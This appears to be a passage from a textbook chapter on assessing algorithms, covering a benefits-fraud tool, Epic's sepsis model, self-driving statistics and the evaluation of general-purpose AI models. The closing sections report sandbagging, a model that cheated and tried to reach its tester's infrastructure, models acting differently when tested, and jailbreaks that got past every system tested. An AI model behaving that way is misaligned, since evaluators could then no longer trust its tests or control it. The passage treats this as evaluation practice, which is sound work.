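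A more serious problem is that departments assess themselves. The instructions tell staff who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a team that never investigated a problem can therefore score better than a team that investigated and found one. Expert review should catch some of these cases, and the 2024 draft proposed that reviewers examine the questionnaire as well as the tool. Publication also lets outsiders challenge the answers. Neither helps much at Level I, where departments need no expert review and may have scored low because they did not look for problems.

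The questionnaire also requires few measurements. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) includes questions on whether the department has compared performance across groups and whether any difference is "justified". The questionnaire sets no limit on errors, and a department can complete it without stating how often the algorithm is wrong. Staff must also say what would happen if they did not deploy the algorithm. The listed answers are all drawbacks, such as slower service or higher costs, so anyone who thinks little would change must write that under "other".

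People affected by the tool have little influence on the score. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could earn the other 67, or 87%, and still take the full deduction. When asked directly whether it consulted the people the tool will affect most, the department can answer "no" and explain why. For the study-permit tool, Immigration News Canada lists consultations with other government offices and staff unions, but none with students.

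The individual questions are still useful. Michigan would have had to state whether its system made decisions that called for judgment, how long the effects could last, and what would happen to people it wrongly included. Honest answers, published before October 2013, would have given critics many grounds for objecting to the system.

### When a regulator demands the assessment

A company or department can also skip the assessment. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The European Commission enforced the pre-launch requirement against TikTok in 2024.

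That April, TikTok offered a new app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission was concerned that the scheme could be addictive, especially for children, and demanded the risk assessment. TikTok missed the first deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok replied that the scheme was for adults only and had a daily limit, but suspended it two days later. TikTok committed to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute, and in August the Commission made that commitment legally binding.

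The case took 105 days, which is fast for a regulator. The Commission could act on TikTok's failure to assess the risks before launch, without proving that the rewards had harmed anyone. But users already had the app by then, and the settlement did not establish how addictive the scheme was. The Commission could also see the feature for itself, whereas a benefits tool that runs inside a government office is much harder for an outsider to notice.

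### Asking the people who could be hurt

Claimants know things about a benefits system that its designers do not. In Michigan, for example, former claimants could have told the agency that they no longer checked its mailbox. *Participatory* assessment involves such people, and their role can range from attending a single meeting to helping design the algorithm.

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a largely shared design process at a charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped to build a model of how they thought the charity should choose, and the models then voted on where each donation should go. Participants felt that their models represented their views. The researchers found that the process improved perceived fairness and the distribution of food, and revealed inconsistencies in the staff's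 decisions. It also took a series of studies with each kind of participant, even though the service's users broadly wanted the same thing. People who fear a fraud investigation have much less in common with the office that runs it, so sharing the design would probably be harder there.

Amsterdam's experience is closer to the agency's. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025) how the city developed a tool to pick out welfare applications for investigation and presented it to a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the project, but the city ran a pilot anyway and abandoned the tool after disappointing results. The experiment cost roughly half a million euros, of which consultation can only have been a small part. The council may have been right for reasons that the pilot did not test,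 but following its advice would have spared the city the cost of the pilot.

These two projects suggest that an agency should consult people while it can still change or drop its plans, and should say beforehand what it will do if they object, though two projects are too few to show how often participation improves an algorithm. The benefits agency could pay a dozen claimants, including some it has wrongly accused, to go through its STPA diagram and say how bad each outcome would be. This would take a few days and cost very little compared with the tool.

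### The agency's limits

An *acceptance threshold* is a limit on a measured harm or error, set before testing, that the algorithm must meet. The agency sets one for each hazard it has decided to control. Its full table would be longer, but these three rows matter most.

| Hazard | Who is hurt | Severity | Threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool flags an honest claim | Any honest claimant | Moderate: a worrying phone call and lost time, while payments continue | At most 2.5% of honest claimants wrongly flagged | Run the tool on old claims that experienced staff have decided from the full file |
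| Wrong flags fall mainly on one group | Honest claimants in that group, such as people with irregular earnings | Moderate to high: repeated suspicion, which may put people off claiming | At most 2.5% of honest claimants wrongly flagged in every group | Use the same claims and count the errors separately for each group |
| Payments stop without a caseworker's decision | Anyone the tool flags, and their household | Severe: missed rent, debt, possibly eviction | No payment stopped without a caseworker's decision | Try to make the software stop a payment without a recorded decision, then check every stop during a trial |

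The 2.5% limit is a share of honest claimants rather than of flags. With 99,000 honest claims a year, it allows up to 2,475 wrong flags. The agency has to set the limit by judging how many honest people it is willing to worry and how many calls its staff can make carefully. If a flag stopped payments, the same limit could leave more than 2,000 honest households without income.

The limit has to hold in every group because the overall rate can be low even when the rate in one group is high. Suppose 5,000 of the honest claimants have irregular earnings and the tool wrongly flags 20% of them, or 1,000 people. If it wrongly flags only 1.5% of the other 94,000, or 1,410 people, the overall rate is 2.4% and the tool passes the first test. The agency should name the groups before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to leave out one in which the tool does badly. Checking whether a tool meets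 the limit in a small group takes more data than people expect.

The third threshold has no percentage because the agency can prevent this hazard by design. The payment software can reject any instruction that does not come from a caseworker. Veterans Affairs Canada applies a similar rule to an AI tool that summarises disability claims. Staff may approve a claim from the summary, but if the summary does not support approval, they must read the whole file before deciding.

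A caseworker who clicks "confirm" on every flag would technically meet this threshold, so the agency needs to define a decision as one where the caseworker has read the file, made a real attempt to speak to the claimant, and written down a reason other than the flag itself.

A tool that never flagged anyone would satisfy all three rows, so the agency will still have to weigh the harms against the benefits when it decides whether to deploy. But it should set these limits in a dated document before any supplier shows it a result. If the best tool on offer wrongly flags 3% of honest claimants, the agency will soon start to see 3% as reasonable. It can still raise the limit then, but it should have to do so publicly and give a reason other than the test result.

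## Measuring errors and working out how much testing is enough

The benefits agency has set its limits, and a supplier offers it a tool. The agency tries the tool on old claims that experienced staff have decided from the full file. The results below are scaled up to a year's 100,000 claims.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
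| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of fraudulent claims that the tool flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of honest claims that it leaves alone, here 97,020 of 99,000, or 98%. The tool wrongly flags the other 2%, a rate that the agency limited to 2.5%. The *base rate* is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, here 1%.

A caseworker looking at a flag needs to know the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent. That is 800 of 2,780, or 29%. About seven in ten of the people the caseworker phones will be honest, even though the tool leaves 98% of honest people alone. There are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the fraud does. With *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *b* for the base rate:

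positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0198) = 29%

A supplier can make a tool look much better by testing it on claims that include a higher proportion of fraud. If half the test claims are fraudulent, 98% of this tool's flags will be right, but only 4% will be right in an office where one claim in 1,000 is fraudulent. Plain accuracy, the share of all claims that the tool gets right, is even less informative. When 1% of claims are fraudulent, this tool scores 97.8%, while a tool that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

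For a tool that only prompts caseworkers, 29% means about three and a half phone calls for each fraud found, compared with 100 if caseworkers picked claims at random. (The fairer comparison is with the claims caseworkers choose now, which the agency has yet to measure.)

Most tools produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. Researchers often summarise a tool's performance over all possible cut-offs with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

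If a tool is well *calibrated*, about 30 of every 100 claims that it rates at a 30% risk turn out to be fraudulent. If the tool halved every probability, it would still rank claims in the same order and keep its AUC, but a caseworker who took its scores literally would underestimate the risk every time. An assessor needs the AUC, the calibration and the table of counts, because only the table shows how many people are wrongly flagged at the cut-off the office will use.

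### Epic's sepsis model

Suppliers' figures often come from the data they used to build the tool, or from similar data. *External validation* means testing the tool on data from places, times or people not covered by the builders' data. A sepsis alarm in American hospitals is a well-known example of why this matters.

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is hard to recognise early, and delay leads to deaths. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for much of the United States, sold hospitals a model that scored every patient's risk at regular intervals. Epic had built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before an independent test was published.

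In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) evaluated the model using the scores it had produced for 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these patients' 38,455 hospitalizations. The model's AUC was 0.63.

The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range that Epic recommended. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations. It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, so its sensitivity was 33%. The other 6,128 alerts were false alarms among the 35,903 hospitalizations without sepsis, so its specificity was 83%.

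Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts were right, or 12%. The formula gives the same answer from the base rate. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of hospitalizations and the model caught 33% of those, so it correctly flagged 2.2% of all hospitalizations. It also raised false alarms in 17% of the remaining 93.4%, or 15.9% of all hospitalizations. Dividing 2.2 by the sum of 2.2 and 15.9 gives 12%. If doctors checked each patient only once, they would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they checked again every time the score passed the cut-off, to find sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case, Healthcare Innovation reports.

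The most damaging comparison showed how little the model added to what doctors were already doing. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 hospitalizations with an alert. Doctors had promptly treated 60% of the 1,709 sepsis cases it missed.

### Epic's reply

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that their low cut-off suited a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would use a higher one and get fewer false alarms. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic added that the model would probably have found those 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed".

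The second point is fair, since 183 is a lot of people. The first is weaker because a higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms but pushed sensitivity below 33%, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on the cut-off.

Epic and the researchers who evaluated its sepsis model measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from hospitals' billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong, Otles and colleagues used criteria closer to those of American health agencies, and discarded scores that came after onset. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. But he also said that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

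Epic later told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis has no "single, universally accepted definition", and that the definition it now uses, an international consensus known as Sepsis-3, did not exist when it developed the first model. This is a reasonable defence of Epic's statisticians, but an alert that comes when the doctor is already ordering antibiotics is too late for a hospital that bought the model as an early warning. The model had the wrong target, the same problem as using medical costs to measure medical need. A hospital could have found this by asking how Epic had decided which patients had sepsis and when.

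### Data leakage

*Data leakage* occurs when a test gives a model information it would not have at the moment people need its answer. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of an AI model for detecting sepsis on about 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had the condition. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A buyer who saw only the first figure would have thought the model excellent.

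A second form of leakage occurs when the same cases, or closely related ones, appear in both the building data and the test data, so the model can have partly memorized the answers. A benefits tool could have both forms of leakage. Its data might include a code that staff enter only after they refer a claim to an investigator. One claimant might also have renewed a claim six times, with four renewals in the building data and two in the test data.

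The agency can take some simple precautions:

- Reconstruct each test claim as it stood on the day the tool would have scored it, and delete everything added later.
- Put all of a person's claims in either the building data or the test data.
- Build the tool on earlier years and test it on a later one.
- Keep the test claims away from the supplier. A supplier who sees the results and adjusts the tool has turned them into building data, and the agency needs fresh claims for the next test.

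If a result looks too good, the agency should find out which inputs the tool relies on most and when each one enters the file.

### What later tests found

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) supports the result from Michigan. It pooled three studies of the original sepsis model, covering 11 sites, and found an AUC of 0.65. Individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a hospital could not have relied on any single figure to predict how well the model would work there. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also did worse than the company had reported. But external validation supported Epic's figure for its patient deterioration model, which had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 at Epic's own sites.

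Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Three large evaluations appeared in 2026. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it at four health systems that had tuned it and were using it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at hospitals around Boston after it had been trained on their data. This was a silent trial, in which the model scored live patients but nobody saw the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version, also silently, at three other hospitals in the area.

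| Evaluation | Hospital visits | AUC | Sensitivity at the chosen cut-off | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model: Wong, Otles and colleagues | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Revised, tuned: Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Revised, trained locally: Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Revised, untuned: Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

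The revised model is clearly better. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients, the new one outperformed the original at every site and every cut-off. It also seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions. When the team counted only predictions made before a clinician first showed concern, its AUC fell by no more than 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found one larger drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they kept only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

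Most alerts are still false. Sepsis occurs in only about 2% to 7% of visits, so a big improvement in the AUC raised the positive predictive value only modestly.

The evaluations also show how much a headline figure depends on choices that a buyer may never hear about, such as how sepsis is defined and which patients are included. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. About two-thirds of the visits in their study were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, most of whom were easy to recognise as free of sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where the decision is harder, the AUC was 0.75. A fraud tool could similarly look good if most of the test claims came from people with no earnings to misreport.

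Measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. Tuttle and colleagues got an AUC of 0.86 when they judged each hospitalization by its highest score. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse sees during a shift.

Leaving patients out of a test can also hide a model's failures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the revised model's scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the other cases, it caught about 42% of all cases.

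The cut-off that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, a health system in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could therefore miss many more patients than it expected, or give its staff far too many alerts. The practical advice in all this work is that each hospital should test the model on its own patients before relying on it.

### Testing the agency's limits

In the agency's own test, the tool wrongly flagged 100 of 5,000 honest claims. That is 2%, under the limit of 2.5%, but another 5,000 claims would have given a slightly different rate. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a measured rate *p* among *n* claims, it runs from about *p* − 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to *p* + 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is about 1.6% to 2.4%, which is entirely below 2.5%, so the tool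 passes the first limit.

The second limit applies the same 2.5% to every group that the agency named in advance. One of these groups is people with irregular earnings. The tool wrongly flagged 16 of their 400 honest claims in the test, or 4%, so it fails this limit. They made up 8% of the honest claimants in the test but received 16% of the wrong flags.

The agency asked for evidence that the tool meets the limit, and this test doesn't provide it. The best estimate is that the tool misses by a wide margin, although the supplier might object that 400 claims are too few to be sure. The confidence interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.4%, so the group's true rate could just be within the limit. The sensible next step is to read the 16 files. If most of them involve a quarter's wages spread evenly over 13 weeks, the agency has found the fault. It could also test more claims from this group, provided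 that it fixes the number beforehand, because a supplier who can keep adding claims until the rate dips below 2.5% will probably succeed eventually.

### Small groups and many groups

A tool can also pass by luck when a group is small. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 4% of honest people in some group, but the test includes only 50 of them. There is a 40% chance that the tool flags one or none of the 50, which would make its error rate for that group appear to be within the limit.

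The number of claims the agency needs depends on how close the true rate is to the limit. MiDAS got most of its findings wrong, so checking 20 files would have exposed the problem. But if the limit is 2.5% and the measured rate is 2%, the agency needs about 3,000 honest claims from the group being tested to get the whole confidence interval below the limit. Staff have to decide every one of those claims by hand.

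Measuring sensitivity requires a large sample for a similar reason. A random sample with 5,000 honest claims will contain only about 50 fraudulent ones. If the tool catches 40 of those, its sensitivity is 80%, but the confidence interval runs from about 66% to 90%. Adding frauds from the agency's past cases would narrow the interval, but those are frauds that somebody already knew how to catch. It is better to draw extra claims from the kinds most likely to be fraudulent, have staff decide them afresh, and weight the results to match the real mix of claims.

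Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. Suppose the tool's true rate is 2% in each of 20 groups, and the agency tests 400 honest claims from each. Any one group has an 18% chance of showing a rate above 2.5%, so three or four of the 20 will probably fail although nothing is wrong. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons* problem. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each comparison, for instance by using 99.75% intervals instead of 95% when there are 20.

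That correction helps scientists avoid announcing false discoveries, but in a safety test it can make real harm to a group easier to dismiss. The agency would do better to name the few groups most at risk, collect enough claims from each, and treat a bad result in any other group as a reason to test that group again on new claims.

The sepsis data show why the effort is worthwhile, because the model's errors varied with patients' age. Tuttle and colleagues found a specificity of 88% overall but only 68% among patients over 69, so the model raised a false alarm for almost a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it almost never raised a false alarm, but it caught only 35% of the sepsis cases. The 35% figure is rough because the group had just 54 cases, and the interval runs from about 24% to 49%.

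### Harms too rare to appear in a test

Some failures are so serious that the agency wants them to be very rare, and a reasonable number of tests may not produce any. A run of tests without a failure still limits how common such failures are likely to be. Suppose each test has a chance *p* of failure and the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another. The chance of no failures in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

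To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

1. (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*

If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This is often called the rule of three. A hundred tests without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 3%, which would affect nearly 3,000 of the agency's honest claimants a year. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 claims, the agency needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. To allow for one failure and still show this, it needs about 47,000 tests.

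### Self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

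In the best case, the car completes the test without a death. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of doing so over 275 million miles. Even a car that caused 80% fewer deaths would have only about a 55% chance, so a much safer car could easily fail the test.

Comparing two rates takes far more driving. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² is 96, and at the human rate that means 8.8 billion miles. If self-driving cars were 20% safer, a company would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. Less serious outcomes need less driving because they are more common. With no failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not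 establish safety by test-driving alone and would also need simulations, other methods and limited pilots.

Ten years later, there is a fleet large enough to compare with those figures. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were down by 82%.

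Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage still too small to detect a difference. It has driven nearly as far as Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, but this doesn't establish whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, because the figure assumes no deaths and uses the human death rate across all types of American road.

The rule of three helps interpret Waymo's results by city. The company reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and the Atlanta area. Its cars had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so their true rate of serious crashes there is probably below 3/67.1, or about 0.04 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. They had driven only 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.35. That is above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta figure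 alone does not yet show that the cars are safer there.

Another reason for caution is that Waymo did the analysis itself, though it publishes the data and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Even so, there is strong evidence that these cars have seriously hurt fewer people on these streets. A reduction of 95% is too large for ordinary differences in record-keeping to explain. Incomplete records also probably make human drivers look safer than they are, because people fail to report many crashes and Waymo corrects for this only in its figures for injuries of any severity.

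But Waymo gathered this evidence only after it had put driverless cars on public roads. When it first decided whether to do so, it relied on other methods, including simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can test thousands of dangerous moments that a car would rarely encounter on the road, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated cars and people are.

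### When the tests are not independent

All these calculations assume that each test is drawn independently from the conditions in which people will use the tool. If that is wrong, the tests the supplier reports may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent tests.

Suppose the agency runs 30,000 old claims without a failure, 100 from each of 300 employers. If a fault in a payroll format affects either all of an employer's claims or none, the agency has effectively done only 300 tests. It can say that fewer than 1% of employers have the fault, but not that the fault affects fewer than one claim in 10,000.

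Usually the claims in a cluster are only somewhat alike. To account for this when estimating an error rate, statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of claims in each cluster and *r* measures how similar their errors are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 100 claims per employer and an *r* of only 0.05, 30,000 claims provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones. Dutta and colleagues had the same problem with the sepsis data, because their model scored each patient every 15 minutes and a patient's scores at 2:00 and 2:15 are hardly separate evidence. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole hospital visits and allowing for patients who came back.

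Repeating a test adds nothing if the software always gives the same answer to the same claim. But an update to the software can introduce a fault that earlier tests could not have found. The engineer Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Waymo's total mileage combines many software releases, so it is a better measure of the programme's record than of the version on the road today. Waymo says that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a useful comparison, and it evaluates each new release separately before use.

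People can also change the conditions. Fraudsters learn which claims the tool flags and write different ones, so a sensitivity of 80% on last year's claims may not last. An attacker looks for the one input in a million that causes a failure and then uses it repeatedly, so a low failure rate on ordinary inputs offers little protection. A general-purpose AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

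Counting trouble-free claims is the wrong way to test the agency's third limit, that no payment stops without a caseworker's decision. Even 30,000 of them would not rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, or about ten claimants a year. Since the payment software can enforce this limit, an engineer should read the code that does so and then try to get around the limit, for example by restarting the software halfway through an instruction or using the login of someone who has left the agency. These attempts are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, but they are much more likely to find a fault than another 30,000 ordinary claims.

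## Testing general-purpose AI models

The benefits agency could measure its fraud tool against a limit because it had already decided what the tool was for and what would happen after a wrong flag. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot decide these things for every possible use, so there is no single error rate to measure.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released in November 2026, are typical general-purpose models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the models designed three working electronic devices during testing, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Customers will also ask for wedding speeches and tax advice, and some will ask for help with a crime. An intended-use statement that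 covered all of this would be too vague to assess.

Unlike a fraud tool, which reads the same few fields in every claim, a general-purpose model accepts any text, so no sample of requests represents what people will send next year. Even a model that fails on only one request in a million will fail about 100 times a day if people send it 100 million requests a day. By the rule of three, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, and the result would hold only for the mix of requests in the test.

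What a model can do also depends on additions, such as a better prompt, a search engine or a program that lets it run code, and on its safeguards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, which anyone can use, has filters that block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and passes those requests to another Claude model. Mythos has looser filters and is mainly for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Assessors cannot assume that test results for one version apply to the other.

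An organisation that wants a model for one job avoids much of this difficulty. If the benefits agency used Fable to summarise claim files, it could specify that use and count the errors in the summaries. But the developer has to decide whether to release the model to everyone, so it tests for abilities and behaviour that would be dangerous in many different uses.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, a well-known example, consists of school-level maths problems. An answer is right if it exactly matches the official one, and the score is used as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone can repeat them. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers mostly report the score as if it were the ability itself. American hospitals made a similar mistake when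 they used patients' predicted costs as a measure of medical need.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for language models, the AI models that work with text. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword, then used an AI model to narrow the 2,189 matches to 522. A team of 29 experts kept 445 of these and recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how its makers chose and scored the tasks, and what they claimed about the results.

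Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Disputed definitions are common in safety work, where a benchmark may try to measure something like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest could not easily tell a real lead from chance. Just 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did.

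The choice of questions can also make a test score misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, because students sit it without calculators. A model's score on that exam does not predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

The review has limits. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A benchmark may also be valid even if the paper presenting it includes no argument that it is. Still, an assessor should not assume that a benchmark measures what its name suggests just because a good conference accepted the paper.

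A precise score can also have doubtful validity. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in an Anthropic benchmark. The 95% confidence interval extends only about 1.4 percentage points either way. But the vulnerabilities were already public, so a buyer should check for data leakage, meaning whether the training data included information about any of them. Finding new vulnerabilities may also be harder than rediscovering published ones.

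A high score on an ability benchmark is evidence that the model can do tasks like those in the set, if it had not already seen the answers. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may have failed for an unrelated reason. For example, about a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required a specific output format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce. A bad score on a benchmark of harmful requests shows a real fault, but a good score is evidence of safe behavior only on requests like those tested.

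Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Once models score near the maximum, a benchmark is *saturated* and can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing the earlier Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives an example from a test of running online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but they do not make the result reassuring. A developer that rejects a worrying score should have to run a better test before release.

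### Testing what a model can do

In a capability test, assessors try to find the most a model can do in a dangerous field, such as breaking into computers. Getting that performance out of the model is called *elicitation*. Assessors use a version with fewer safeguards so that they do not mistake a refusal for inability. They also give the model the tools a determined user would have, rewrite the instructions when it gets stuck, and let it try repeatedly.

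Repeated attempts can change an assessment's conclusion. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁰). An assessor who ran the task once would probably report that the model could not do it. The 88% figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying and loses little with each failure.

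Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* says it tests them for possible misuse in cyberattacks under "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off.

A model's success on a test shows that it has the ability under those conditions, but a failure shows only that the testers could not make it succeed with the time and tools they had. Someone outside the team may do better a month later with a new tool. Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried in order to judge a report that a model "cannot" do something.

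Two other problems can distort the result. A model might *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse than it could. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging in Mythos 5.1, which is mildly reassuring. A model can also appear more capable than it is by cheating. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests, and treats its count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some cases. In one test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to reach AISI's testing infrastructure and set off a security alert. It did no damage, but the case shows why assessors need to read what a model did as well as count its passes.

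### Attacking the safeguards

*Red-teaming* is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. Capability testers often remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them, while a red team may attack the safeguards as a hostile user would.

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, describes the institute's search for "universal jailbreaks", general ways around a model's safety rules. The time its red-teamers needed to find one rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. However, they could still bypass the safety rules of every system they tested in some way.

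A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the developer can try to fix it. If the testers fail, they have shown only that the safeguards withstood them for as long as they tried. Anthropic says it found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1. Readers can learn more from this finding if the report also gives the number of testers, their skill and the hours they spent.

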